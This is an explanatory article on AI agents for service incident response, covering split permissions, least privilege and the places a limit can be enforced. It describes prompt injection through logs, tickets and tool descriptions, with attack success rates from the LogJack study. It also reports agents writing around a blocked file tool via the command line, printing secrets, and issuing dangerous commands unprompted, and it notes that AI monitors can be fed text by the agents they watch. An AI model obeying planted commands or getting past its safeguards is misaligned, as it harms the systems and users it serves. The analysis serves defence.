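# Incident response by several AI agents with separate permissions: read-only monitoring, sandboxed code proposals and broad search

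## How an incident is handled, and which agents take part

Incident response for online services is the work of getting a failed service running again and finding out why it failed. Engineers do it using monitoring screens, source code and their own memory. AI agents, which are language models connected to software they can operate, now do part of it. Microsoft offers one for its Azure cloud that acknowledges an alert within seconds, queries the monitoring data and compares the failure with recent releases and past incidents. It then proposes a repair or carries one out, depending on how much freedom the customer allows. *AI First Responder*, a short write-up of the practice as a reusable pattern, allows agents less freedom. They may read production, the live system that customers use, but they can only prepare changes to it, as a draft, a script or a button to press, and a person must approve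 each change before it is made.

A stricter design splits the work among several agents and gives each one only the permissions it needs. One reads monitoring data, one writes a fix that it cannot deploy, one searches widely without changing anything, and a coordinator assigns the work. If an attacker misleads or takes over one of the agents, how much the split limits the damage depends on details that are easiest to follow in a single case.

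### A failed checkout, from alert to written record

In this invented example, an online shop's checkout service receives a customer's basket, checks any discount code, charges the card and writes the order to a database. At 14:00 the team releases a new version with a bug. Each request borrows one of a limited number of database connections, but the new version never returns the connection if the customer enters an invalid discount code. By 14:05 the connections are running out and customers who try to pay get an error page.

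At 14:10 a monitoring rule fires because more than 5% of checkout requests have been failing for five minutes. It sends an alert, which is a notification meant for a person to read, and this one rings the phone of the on-call engineer, whose turn it is to be reachable and to act on the live system. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of five minutes for services that customers use directly and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. The shorter time is needed because a service that must be available 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes per quarter.

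The engineer starts with triage, which means judging how bad the failure is, whom it affects and what cannot wait. Restoring service comes before explaining the fault. The engineer can't use the usual remedy of going back to the previous version, because this release also changed the layout of the orders table and the old version cannot write to it. So the engineer restarts the checkout servers, which frees the connections, though they will run out again in perhaps fifteen minutes.

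Diagnosis can now begin. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* separates the symptom (what is broken) from the cause (why), and one of its examples fits the shop closely: a website returns errors because its database servers refuse connections. To get from one to the other the engineer uses telemetry, the data that a running system records about itself. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* distinguishes three kinds:

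- **Metrics** are numbers aggregated over time. Here the share of failed requests climbs from 14:05.
- **Traces** record the path of a single request through several services. Here the failing requests get as far as the database step and wait there.
- **Logs** are timestamped messages. Here they contain connection timeouts and, before those, a run of rejected discount codes, each with the text that the customer typed.

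Google defines a root cause as a defect whose repair gives confidence that the event won't happen again in the same way. One incident may have several root causes, and the shop's has at least two: the code that keeps the connection, and the lack of a test with an invalid discount code. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a security analysis of AI agents for IT operations by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, uses "remediation" to mean repairing the underlying fault, so restarting the servers doesn't count.

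The repair is submitted as a pull request, a proposed code change that is reviewed before it joins the main code. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the stages. The author works on a branch, a separate line of the code, and then opens the pull request, which shows reviewers every changed line and the results of automated tests. Reviewers comment, the author revises, and someone with permission merges the change into the main code. A team can have the code host enforce this order. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* describes rules that disable the merge button until another collaborator has approved the change and the required tests have passed. After the merge, somebody must still deploy the new version, that is, put it into production, before it helps the shop's customers.

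The last step is the postmortem, a written record with a timeline of what happened and a list of things to fix. It depends on notes taken during the incident, and Google's *Incident Response* lists keeping a working record of debugging and mitigation among its basic principles. All of this work takes longer than the outage. Google found that root-cause analysis, remediation and follow-up together took an average of six hours per incident.

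Human teams limited who could change a system during an incident before they had AI agents. Google's *Managing Incidents* says only the operations team should modify the system, and it uses a fictional outage to show why. A colleague deploys a change to processor settings without telling the engineer in charge, and the surviving servers restart and fail. The chapter adds that people with clearly separate duties can work more freely because they don't need to second-guess one another. With software agents, a team can use permissions to enforce the limit on who makes changes, instead of relying on voluntary compliance.

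### Agents and the tools they call

"Agent" has had many definitions, and Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A tool is an operation that the surrounding program offers to the model, such as querying the logs or running the tests. The model only produces text. When that text contains a tool request, the program performs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again, until the task is done or the program stops the loop. Permissions depend on this arrangement, because the program is ordinary software that can refuse a request.

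Pasquini and colleagues describe the incident-response loop in three stages. An alert activates the agent, the agent queries telemetry over several rounds, and it submits a diagnosis with a proposed remedy. It may submit these to an engineer, or to another agent that applies the remedy through a command line without human intervention.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that every new data source used to need its own connector. Under MCP, the owner of a data source runs a server, and the agent's program connects to it as a client. The client asks for a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a specification of its inputs. The model picks a tool, the client sends the call, and the server returns a result. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the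 list may vary with the credential sent with the request, which is a token, key or role that a service checks before it allows an action. A code host can therefore leave the merge tool off the list it returns to an agent that isn't allowed to merge. The same specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call.

### Four agents and one engineer

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) defines a multi-agent system as several instances of a language model with separate conversations, coordinated through code. In the shop, the alert that rings the engineer's phone also starts the first agent, the coordinator. It assigns the telemetry agent to find out when the errors began and where requests get stuck, and at the same time assigns the search agent to look for recent changes and similar past failures. The telemetry agent reports the climb in errors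 from 14:05, the wait for connections and the rejected codes. The search agent finds the change that went out at 14:00 and an old incident record about the same kind of leak in another service.

The coordinator combines the findings and hands them to the code agent. That agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files, the network and credentials. It reproduces the failure there, writes a short fix and the missing test, and opens a pull request. The engineer, who has been restarting servers in the meantime, reads, approves, merges and deploys the change.

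The shop grants the following permissions and no others.

| Participant | May read | May change | May send data to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry agent | Logs, metrics and traces of the checkout service and of the services it calls | Nothing | The monitoring system (queries); the coordinator (findings) |
| Code agent | A copy of the checkout repository; the coordinator's task | Files in its sandbox; its own branch and pull request, without merge right | The code host (branch and pull request); the coordinator |
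| Search agent | All repositories, internal documents and past incident records; the public web | Nothing | Search engines and websites (queries and page requests); the coordinator |
| Coordinator | The alert; the other agents' reports | The shared incident document | The other three agents; the chat channel that the engineer reads |
| On-call engineer | Everything above | The live system; the main code, by merging | Colleagues, customers and suppliers |

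### Prompt injection and least privilege

The main reason to distrust an agent that works correctly is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material the agent reads to make it follow the attacker's wishes. The attacker can address the model directly, but the more important form here is indirect injection, where the text sits in a web page, document or database that the model consults later. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes a demonstration in which a calendar event's description, a tool for reading the calendar and a tool for running code were enough to expose private data to theft. Pasquini and colleagues attacked incident agents through logs, and the shop's logs include whatever customers type into the discount box. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says the usual countermeasures try to impose a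 distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. It suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant with real authority that an outsider can talk into misusing that authority. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the centre's David C, who advises reducing the risk and impact instead of hoping for a fix, and says that if the remaining risk is intolerable, a language model may be the wrong tool for the job.

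Reducing the impact is an old aim in computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for shared computers. Under one of them, least privilege, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The principle's main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of programs to audit after a misuse. With the permissions above, if an unexplained change appears in the live checkout system at 14:40, the engineer's account is the only one that needs examining first.

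The shop also follows two of the other principles. The first is that access should rest on explicit permission and be refused by default, which is why anything missing from the table is forbidden. The second is that a lock that needs two keys is sturdier than a lock that needs one, because a single deception is not enough to open it. The shop applies this principle when one party writes a change and another merges it. The paper's glossary defines confinement, the concern behind the table's last column, as letting a borrowed program use data while making sure the program cannot release it. The search agent is poorly confined by this definition. It is not allowed to change anything, but every query it sends to an outside website contains words that the site's owner can read.

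Least privilege is harder to apply to an incident than to routine work, because at 14:10 nobody knows which permissions the job will need. If the fault had been in a network device whose logs the telemetry agent isn't allowed to read, the agent would have searched in the wrong place. But a team that grants enough access to handle every possible fault ends up granting access to nearly everything.

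### Why the work is divided

Most builders who use several agents do so for reasons other than security, most obviously speed. In *AI First Responder*, the coordinator starts three sub-agents in parallel, one for logs and code, one for past incidents and one for recent code changes. The time saved matters when a service is allowed only 13 minutes of downtime a quarter. But the gain is limited because the code agent has little to work on until somebody has a diagnosis. Anthropic observed, with an earlier generation of models, that multi-agent systems were poorly suited to work with many dependencies between agents. It also found that they used about fifteen times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers bill for) as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times for a single agent.

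Another reason for using separate agents is the context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) describes how every file and abandoned idea stays in the window during a long session, which slows responses and raises the cost. Willison considers easing this limit the key benefit of sub-agents. An hour of checkout logs could fill a window by itself. If the telemetry agent reads them and passes on half a page, the code agent can use its own window for code.

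Only separate permissions are a security measure, since the shop could give all four agents the same administrator credential without losing either of these benefits, speed or space. If speed were the only concern, the shop would also draw the boundaries differently. *AI First Responder* has a single sub-agent read both logs and code, which is sensible for a quick diagnosis but puts text that outsiders can influence in front of the same model as the source code. Separate permissions exist only where some service can tell the agents apart. Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity that receives an authorisation a principal and treat it as the unit of accountability. By that definition, four agents sharing one credential are a single principal, even if their instructions give them different roles.

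## Where a permission is enforced: instructions, tools, credentials and network

An agent's effective authority is everything that its credentials, tools, network routes and helper services let it do, even if its role is called read-only. Suppose the shop's read-only telemetry agent queries the monitoring system with a token that an engineer created for an earlier job. If the token also permits silencing alerts, the agent can turn off alerts for the checkout service.

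An agent needs a complete path to an effect to bring it about. To merge a pull request, it needs a tool that can send the request, a network route to the code host and a credential that the host accepts. Removing any one of these blocks that path, but there are often several paths to the same effect, and the agent needs only one. A code agent without a merge tool can still merge if it has a command line, an internet connection and a token with merge rights, because a typed command can send the same request as the missing tool. Paths through helper services are easy to overlook. If the search agent can ask a deployment bot to restart a server, it can restart servers through the bot even though it holds no server credentials.

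### Four places to set a limit

A team can set a limit on an agent in the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before its task), the list of tools, the credential, or the network and sandbox settings. It helps to compare these options by assuming that an attacker fully controls the model's output, including every tool request. A real injection may give the attacker less control, but a limit that holds under this assumption doesn't depend on how well the model resists injection.

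A rule in the system prompt does not reliably enforce a permission. In guidance reported in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, write that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden". *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using three criteria that James Anderson set out in 1972 for any mechanism that controls access. The mechanism must check every access, be impossible for the program it controls to alter, and be simple enough for someone to verify. A prompt rule fails all three because the model may not follow it, injected text arrives in the same input and can override it, and nobody can inspect a neural network closely enough to prove what the rule will do.

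Good behaviour by the model still helps. Li and colleagues changed files after a coding agent had read them but before it wrote to them. Their changes survived in all 99 valid runs with a real model, because the model either reread the file or only added to it. Most of the programs they tested did not enforce either behaviour. A careful model can therefore protect a team against many accidents, but not against someone who controls what the model writes.

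Ordinary software enforces a tool list. According to Anthropic's *Permission policies*, the company's agent platform denies any call to a tool that the developer hasn't enabled. OpenCode, one of the eleven coding agents whose source code *Harness Engineering* (2026) examines, hides denied tools from the model. An attacker can use only the tools on the list, but can call them in any order, as often as the program permits, and with any arguments. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore treats the list as one of five levels at which least privilege has to hold. The other four cover whether the current step needs the tool, which arguments it receives, how much data comes back to the model, and how much authority a subagent gets. For example, a log-query tool that accepts any service name lets an attacker read every log its credential can reach, even if the task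 concerned only the checkout service.

An agent that is allowed to use a command line can get around most of the restrictions on its other tools. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, in isolated containers and with the same underlying model. Gemini CLI's file tool blocks writing outside the project folder, even in the mode that switches off approval prompts. When the researchers asked for a file outside the folder, the model wrote it through the command line in all five runs, without any prompting from an attacker. In four of those runs, the file tool had first blocked the attempt.

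A credential's limits are harder to bypass because the service receiving the request enforces them. GitHub rejects a merge if the token lacks merge rights, whether the request comes from an approved tool, a typed command or a copy of the token on another machine. An attacker can still do anything the token permits, including things the task never required. If the agent can read the token and has any egress (a path for data to leave its environment), the attacker can also copy the token out and use it until it expires.

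Network and sandbox settings apply to every process inside the environment, including commands. Li and colleagues rate a sandbox on the host computer as meeting all three of Anderson's criteria. An attacker inside the sandbox can still use whatever it contains and make any request that a permitted destination accepts. For example, the shop's code agent has to reach the code host to submit its branch, so it could put stolen text in the branch. A sandbox also doesn't separate two agents that share it.

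AWS describes the aim as a "security box" that is external to the agent, deterministic, and in the path of every interaction with the outside world. Complete coverage is difficult, as Gemini CLI's file tool shows. AWS also suggests that specialised AI agents may one day replace some of the deterministic limits, but Li and colleagues give a reason for caution. They tested two monitors that use a model to decide whether another agent's action may proceed. Both failed safely, blocking the action whenever the monitor's answer was missing or malformed. But both also read text written by the monitored agent, so whoever controls that agent can send text to the monitor. The researchers did not try to exploit this.

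### A tutorial in which the prompt holds the rule

Two published sample programs for incident response put their limits in different places. *Build an SRE incident response agent with Claude Managed Agents* (Bhat, 2026), an Anthropic tutorial, uses a single agent. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large services running.) After an alert that a checkout service keeps crashing, the agent reads the logs, finds that the service's memory limit is too low, edits the configuration, opens a pull request, asks a person for approval and merges the change.

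The system prompt forbids the agent to merge a pull request unless the approval request has returned "approved". But the agent always has access to the merge tool, and the handler (the application code that carries out the call) marks the pull request as merged without checking for approval. The rule exists only in the instructions, so an attacker who controlled the model's output could skip the approval request and merge directly.

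In fairness, this is a tutorial. Its code host is a mock that writes to a list in memory, and Bhat leaves the handler to the reader, who is to decide what each custom tool really does. Anthropic's documentation makes the same division: its permission policies don't apply to custom tools, and the application is responsible for deciding whether to run them. Anyone who adapts the sample has to add the missing check. In outline it could look like this:

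```python
approved = {}  # pull request number -> fingerprint of the approved change

# Runs when the engineer presses "Approve". The model cannot call it.
def record_approval(pr_number):
    approved[pr_number] = fingerprint(prs[pr_number - 1]["diff"])

# Inside the handler for the merge tool:
n = args["pr_number"]
if approved.get(n) != fingerprint(prs[n - 1]["diff"]):
    return {"merged": False, "error": "no approval for this change"}
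prs[n - 1]["merged"] = True
```

The model can still request a merge at any time, but the request is now refused unless the engineer has approved the change. The fingerprint, a short value computed from the text of the change, matters with a real code host because somebody could alter the pull request after the engineer approved it. The approval request also needs fixing, because in the sample it contains a summary written by the agent but no pull request number, so the application can't tell which change the engineer meant to approve. The application should look up the change and show that to the engineer instead of the summary. A simpler fix is to delete the merge tool and let the engineer merge, as the checkout shop does.

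Bhat ends by suggesting replacements for the mock parts, which are supposed to make the agent ready for on-call work. These replacements change the agent's limits again. GitHub's own MCP server replaces the custom tools, and the sample doesn't filter which of the server's tools the agent can use. On Anthropic's platform, each call to an MCP tool needs its own confirmation by default. A merge would therefore wait for a person's approval, which is better than the mock, but so would reading a file. During an outage, a team will be tempted to let all the server's tools run without confirmation, and an example in Anthropic's documentation configures a GitHub server this way. Only the prompt would then restrict merging, unless the code host enforced its own review rule. The team can avoid this by setting the policy for each tool separately, allowing reads and requiring confirmation for merges.

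Under the platform's third setting, "auto", the server judges each call partly by what the developer has asked for, using user messages as evidence. Bhat's program passes the alert to the agent as a user message, so if an alert quoted text typed by a customer, that text would count as evidence of the developer's intent. Anthropic warns against relaying untrusted input this way without requiring confirmation for risky tools.

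To let the agent read live logs, Bhat suggests putting keys for the monitoring service Datadog in the sandbox's environment and having the agent send queries from the command line, where commands run without confirmation. The agent can then do anything in Datadog that those keys permit, including deleting a dashboard if they allow it.

### A guide in which the program holds the rule

OpenAI's 2026 guide *Build an SRE agent for incident response* starts from a similar failure. A checkout service returns errors on 18.7% of requests after a code change cut its maximum number of connections from 64 to 8. The bot investigates, posts its findings in the team's chat and proposes going back to the previous version.

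The bot's access to GitHub has three limits, each guarding against a different mistake. The bot connects to a read-only address of GitHub's MCP server, which offers no tools that write. An allowlist cuts the remaining tools to five, which list and read commits, pull requests and files. The token grants only read access to the contents and pull requests of a single repository. If a developer later added a writing tool to the allowlist by accident, the token would still prevent the write. According to the guide, the token's permissions enforce the restriction to one repository, and the variable that names the repository only tells the agent where to look.

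For changes to production, the bot has a tool called `propose_rollback`, which the guide tells developers to leave without an automatic handler. A call to it stays pending until someone presses a button in the chat. The application then returns the decision to the agent with the value `"executed": False`, and an engineer has to carry out any rollback separately. The full sample also validates the service and version before it asks anyone. An attacker who controlled the model could propose a rollback to the wrong version but could not carry it out, because the program contains no code for performing rollbacks.

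| | Bhat's tutorial | OpenAI's guide |
|---|---|---|
| Tool for changing production | Merges when the model calls it | Creates a proposal that waits for a person |
| Effect of approval | The model receives "approved" and then calls the merge tool | The program records a decision and executes nothing |
| GitHub access | Mock; the suggested replacement is GitHub's MCP server with no tool filter | Read-only address, five tools, token for one repository |
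| Source of telemetry | Uploaded log file; the suggested replacement is the command line with Datadog keys | A function in the application, outside the sandbox |
| Secrets in the sandbox | None in the mock version; Datadog keys in the suggested one | The OpenAI key |
| Network access from the sandbox | Set to "limited" | No restriction in the container settings shown |

The OpenAI design is the safer one to copy for the changes that matter most, although its safer rollback means the bot can't restore the service by itself overnight. It is weaker on the network. The guide starts its sandbox as a Docker container, and the settings it shows don't restrict outgoing connections, so a compromised agent that could run commands there could send out what it had read.

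### The confused deputy

In both programs, a model reads text that an outsider may have written and can use authority that belongs to somebody else. In the NCSC's guidance, a system in this position is a "confusable deputy". The original phrase, "confused deputy", dates from 1988, when Hardy told a nearly true story in *The Confused Deputy* about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

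Tymshare's compiler collected usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to that directory. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler open it because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

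Hardy couldn't find a faulty line of code. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that licensed it, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Checking the file name wouldn't have solved the problem, because some users had good reasons to write to that directory and it held other sensitive files besides the billing file. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between their two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy concluded that programs should use capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give.

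The merge handler in Bhat's mock has the same problem as the compiler. It takes a pull request number and merges that pull request with the application's authority, so anyone who controls the model can choose which one is merged. The check above works a little like a capability because it ties the authority to one change that a person has approved.

OpenAI's bot has a second potential deputy, AWS DevOps Agent, a service that investigates failures in Amazon's cloud. The guide gives this connection its own access token but, unlike the GitHub connection, no list of allowed tools. The guide calls for a read-only AWS integration, and the bot's instructions tell it not to change infrastructure. But whether the connection is actually read-only depends on the AWS agent's permissions within AWS. If those permissions allow changes, the bot may be able to make changes through the agent.

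Capabilities only partly solve this problem for agents. They would have prevented the Tymshare incident because the user told the compiler to write to a file that the user had no permission to write to. But an attacker may need only a file that the agent is allowed to change. The code agent must be able to write to its own branch, and a capability for that branch would let it write a backdoor there as easily as a fix.

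### What subagents inherit

OpenAI's incident bot may run up to three subagents at once, but the guide defines one list of tools for the whole session. According to OpenAI's documentation, subagents inherit the MCP tools with their credentials and allowlists, and they share the files and command line of one environment. They can't use function tools, which the application itself runs, so `propose_rollback` stays with the main agent. This restriction has little to do with how the work is divided, because the function that fetches metrics and logs also stays with the main agent. A subagent told to act as the telemetry agent could read the source code on GitHub but couldn't call that function directly.

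Subagents also inherited their parents' write permissions in the coding agents that Li and colleagues tested. The researchers replaced the model with a script, so that the results would depend only on the program, and had subagents try to write outside the project folder. In all 45 runs, across three products and three permission modes, the subagent could do so exactly when its parent could. The runs covered only particular versions, without their interactive interfaces. Claude Code's documentation describes subagents with their own permissions, so inheritance is avoidable, but it is the default.

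Li and colleagues report that credentials stored in environment variables or configuration files pass to every tool process, subagent and MCP server. In their tests, a process running under Codex CLI, Claude Code or Gemini CLI could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user, including API keys. When asked to read such a secret, the model printed it in five of five runs in Codex CLI and four of five in Claude Code. In Gemini CLI, the model masked the secret every time, although the program would have let it print the value.

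So it matters which secrets are in the sandbox. OpenAI's guide keeps the Slack, GitHub and AWS credentials outside it but puts the OpenAI key inside, where the agent's commands can probably read it. The guide sets up only one OpenAI key, and the application returns the engineer's decision on a rollback through the same OpenAI service. Unless OpenAI limits what the key can do from inside the sandbox, a process there might use it to return a decision the engineer never made. This could create a false record of approval, but it wouldn't cause a rollback, because approval doesn't execute anything in the guide's design.

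Other designs pass on fewer permissions. In OpenCode, a subagent inherits its parent's prohibitions but not its permissions, so the parent can't use a subagent to escape a ban. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends narrowing authority each time one agent hands work to another, and checking authorisation again at every privileged action. Its principle is that "upstream output should not be treated as proof of authorisation". In the shop, the code host would then not accept a merge just because the coordinator sent a message claiming that the engineer had approved it.

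A team can't foresee every permission an incident will require, so it may prefer to narrow permissions during the response. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes newer systems that adjust permissions while the agent works. One of them, PAuth, derives permissions from the wording of the task, but the wording can be ambiguous, and a manipulated prompt may lead to broader permissions than anyone intended. If the coordinator writes the task after reading a poisoned log report, the attacker can also influence the permissions.

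The shop therefore has to start its four agents separately, each with its own credential, tool list and sandbox, rather than start one session and give each subagent a different job description. Ordinary code has to set these in advance, because a coordinator that could choose them would effectively have every permission it could grant.

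## Read-only telemetry agents: what they cannot do and what they still can

Of the shop's four agents, the telemetry agent is the easiest to restrict. It needs only one credential, and the monitoring system can refuse every request from that credential except queries. The usual case for trusting such an agent assumes that harm requires changing something and that this agent can't change anything. Both assumptions have exceptions, some of them serious.

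### Harm without a change, and changes caused by reading

A read-only agent can still do harm by exposing secrets it reads. Logs often contain information their owners didn't mean to store, such as a customer's address in an error message or an access token that a developer printed while testing. When an agent copies this information into its report, different people can read it. AWS states that its DevOps Agent does not filter personal data out of summaries, and it advises customers to remove such data before storing logs. In October 2026, AWS added a similar warning to the agent's *What's new* page about CloudTrail, Amazon's record of requests to its services. If a request to the agent contains an unexpected field, CloudTrail stores that field exactly as sent, including any password in it.

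A leaked credential also weakens the second premise, because whoever obtains it may be able to make changes that the agent couldn't. The shop's telemetry agent can send data only to the monitoring system and the coordinator, so a secret would have to pass through another channel to get out, such as the search agent's web queries.

The agent can also do harm by being wrong, because the engineer and the agent's peers (the other agents on the incident) act on its findings. If it wrongly blames the database, the engineer may restart a healthy database, or the code agent may write a fix for a fault that doesn't exist. An agent's reach, meaning every effect it can cause directly or by getting a peer or a person to act, is therefore wider than its permissions.

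Some operations that count as reads still change things. Taking a message from a work queue usually hides it, at least for a while, from the program that was supposed to process it. Queries also use computing time and money, and during an outage a heavy query competes with the engineer's own queries. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, which describes an AI agent that investigates intrusions, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) argue that an agent with unrestricted access to an account's history will keep fetching context until its window is full, and that nearly all of that context will be routine activity. A team can cap the time range, the number of rows and the spending, but it has to set those caps separately because a read-only permission doesn't include them.

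### How AWS restricts its agent

Customers give AWS DevOps Agent access through roles, which are named sets of permissions that a program takes on temporarily. The agent has one role in the customer's main account and one in each additional account the customer connects. A policy attached to the role can specify which services, resources and regions the agent may read, for example only functions whose names begin with "production-". AWS warns that the agent's map of the application doesn't show everything the agent can access, and that only these policies limit its access. But if the policies are too restrictive, the agent may miss a root cause in supporting infrastructure.

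The roles belong to an Agent Space, which AWS treats as the main security boundary. Each space has its own accounts, permissions and connections to outside products. If the shop gave its warehouse team a separate space, text planted in the warehouse logs couldn't make that team's agent read the checkout logs. By December 2026, AWS had begun to market the service as AWS Ops Agent, and a lead space could coordinate an investigation across several others. Each space keeps its own access, but conclusions, including any false ones, can now pass between spaces.

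AWS's security documentation from June 2026 states that the agent's tools can't alter resources except by opening tickets and support cases, even if the customer's role would allow more. Since July, commands from the agent's sandbox also pass through a proxy that allows only reads. AWS enforces both limits outside the model, so they should hold even if an attacker controls everything the model writes.

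The exception for tickets matters, even though a ticket changes nothing in production, because a ticket is a request for someone to act. AWS also lets customers start investigations automatically from tickets, so in some companies a ticket can start another agent. An attacker who can influence what the agent writes in tickets therefore has a way to reach both people and other agents.

The agent also keeps a journal of every reasoning step and action, and it can't modify an entry once recorded. An investigator can later see which log line the agent read just before it settled on a diagnosis. AWS presents the journal as a safeguard against injections that try to hide malicious actions, and it probably is one, but it doesn't prevent those actions. If the agent accepts a false explanation, that explanation will appear in the journal like any other diagnosis.

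Customers can weaken these protections by connecting their own MCP servers. AWS warns that such tools may lack the controls on its built-in ones, and tells customers to allow them only read-only actions. That advice is harder to follow than it sounds, because the model also reads each tool's description. *Log-To-Leak* (2026) studies a malicious tool described as a way to save logs. The description leads the model to call the tool at the end of a task and pass it the user's question, the name and response of the server it used, and the answer it is about to give. The agent then answers as usual. A team might well approve such a tool as harmless record-keeping, and a read-only agent could then leak data through it.

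Since 25 August 2026, customers have also been able to let the agent make changes, which AWS calls directed actions and leaves off by default. Takayama (2026) enabled and tested them in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*. The customer registers a second role, which sets the agent's maximum permissions. An operator must approve each change, and the agent then receives a temporary credential for only that operation and those resources. AWS keeps a list of supported operations, and the agent refuses some others, such as deleting resources, even if the role permits them and the operator approves.

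These extra limits matter because the role can be very broad. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, the ready-made policy for such changes, permits nearly every action outside account, identity and credential management. In Takayama's first test, the fault was a deleted firewall rule. The policy would have let the agent restore the rule, but the agent couldn't because that operation wasn't on the list of supported ones. In the second test, the agent added a missing network route after Takayama approved the change, and the application recovered.

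Administrators can now switch off this product's "read-only" setting, so developers who connect OpenAI's incident bot to the service need to check it too. Since 5 August, customers have also been able to extend the agent's read access to include starting queries in Athena, which searches stored files and normally bills by the amount of data scanned, and decrypting data with Amazon's key service. Neither changes production, but Athena queries can run up a bill and decryption can expose data that its owner had encrypted.

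### A duty that customers can only partly meet

AWS makes customers responsible for some of the protection against injection. They must ensure that all connected sources contain "trusted data" and limit who can use the systems that produce logs and tickets. This is reasonable for some sources, because a company can decide which employees may edit resource labels or internal tickets. AWS rightly points out that those employees could attack the agent.

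A public service's logs are different because they exist to record what strangers did, such as what they typed into the shop's discount box. Manivannan and Alharthi describe cloud telemetry as partly written by adversaries. Clients choose the names of stored files and the strings that identify their browsers. Cloud providers record both word for word, and investigators need them to. If the shop had stopped logging rejected codes so that its logs held only trusted data, the telemetry agent would have lost the clue that explained the outage.

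No company that serves the public can meet the duty as AWS words it, but it can find out which fields outsiders fill in and treat those differently. Manivannan and Alharthi propose separating the fields the provider generates, such as the time and the account, from those the client supplies. Software would then limit the length of the client-supplied text, neutralise special characters and mark it as data before the model reads it. Their prototype uses only provider-generated fields to group events into sessions, but it doesn't implement the rest, which they consider a precondition for production use.

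### Commands planted in logs

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measures what happens when an agent with ordinary command access reads planted text. Its 42 test items, 32 attacks and 10 harmless controls, are application logs, error reports, build output and similar records, stored as real AWS resources. Each attack presents a command as the fix for an error. The command might, for example, grant an account more permissions or download and run a program. The attacker needs no special access, since many applications log the input that caused an error.

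The agent had three tools for reading and two that accepted any command. The test program intercepted the commands, so "executed" here means only that the model issued the command. Shah tested eight models under three system prompts: one said the agent could investigate and fix issues, another added that it should not execute any fixes, and the last told it to execute fixes directly. Shah ran each attack five times, for 160 trials per model and prompt. The table gives the share of trials in which the first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word, and the share with any dangerous command.

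| Model | Planted command, fixes allowed | Planted command, told not to fix | Any dangerous command, fixes allowed | Any dangerous command on harmless logs, fixes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% |
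| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's zero means only that it never issued a planted command. In nearly a fifth of the attack trials it issued a dangerous command of its own, which it never did on the harmless logs. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands of its own about as often on harmless logs as on attacks, so its 15.6% may have little to do with the planted text. Some of the harmless items are reports of resolved incidents that include the commands used, and a model that runs those commands again is dangerous even without an attacker. Shah identified dangerous commands by matching patterns and calls the method brittle, so small differences in the last two columns don't mean much.

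Spotting an attack didn't always prevent it. Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed a suspicious web address in one planted command, removed the address and issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a production setting.

Telling the models not to execute fixes helped most of them greatly, but this was only an instruction, like the merge rule in Bhat's tutorial. The models still had the command tools, and Llama used them as the attacker wanted in 30% of trials. Explicitly asking for fixes had mixed effects. On the six attacks that tried to run foreign code, the number that succeeded rose from 22 of 30 to 28 for GPT-4o and fell from 29 to 19 for Llama.

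Filters that look for injected text missed nearly all of the 32 attacks. Microsoft's Prompt Shield and an open-source classifier each caught one, and Google's Model Armor caught none. Amazon's filter didn't inspect the results of tool calls. The filters detected the same attacks when Shah submitted them without the surrounding log formatting. Timestamps and service names seem to have made the text look like routine operations. AWS lists injection classifiers among DevOps Agent's safeguards, but Shah didn't test that product or any other production agent.

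Shah ran these tests on 9 and 10 April 2026, and some of the models were already old then. Their makers have since released much stronger ones, but there appears to be no published rerun with them. The gap between the best and worst models in the table gives some reason to expect better results today, at least against these attacks, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much better.

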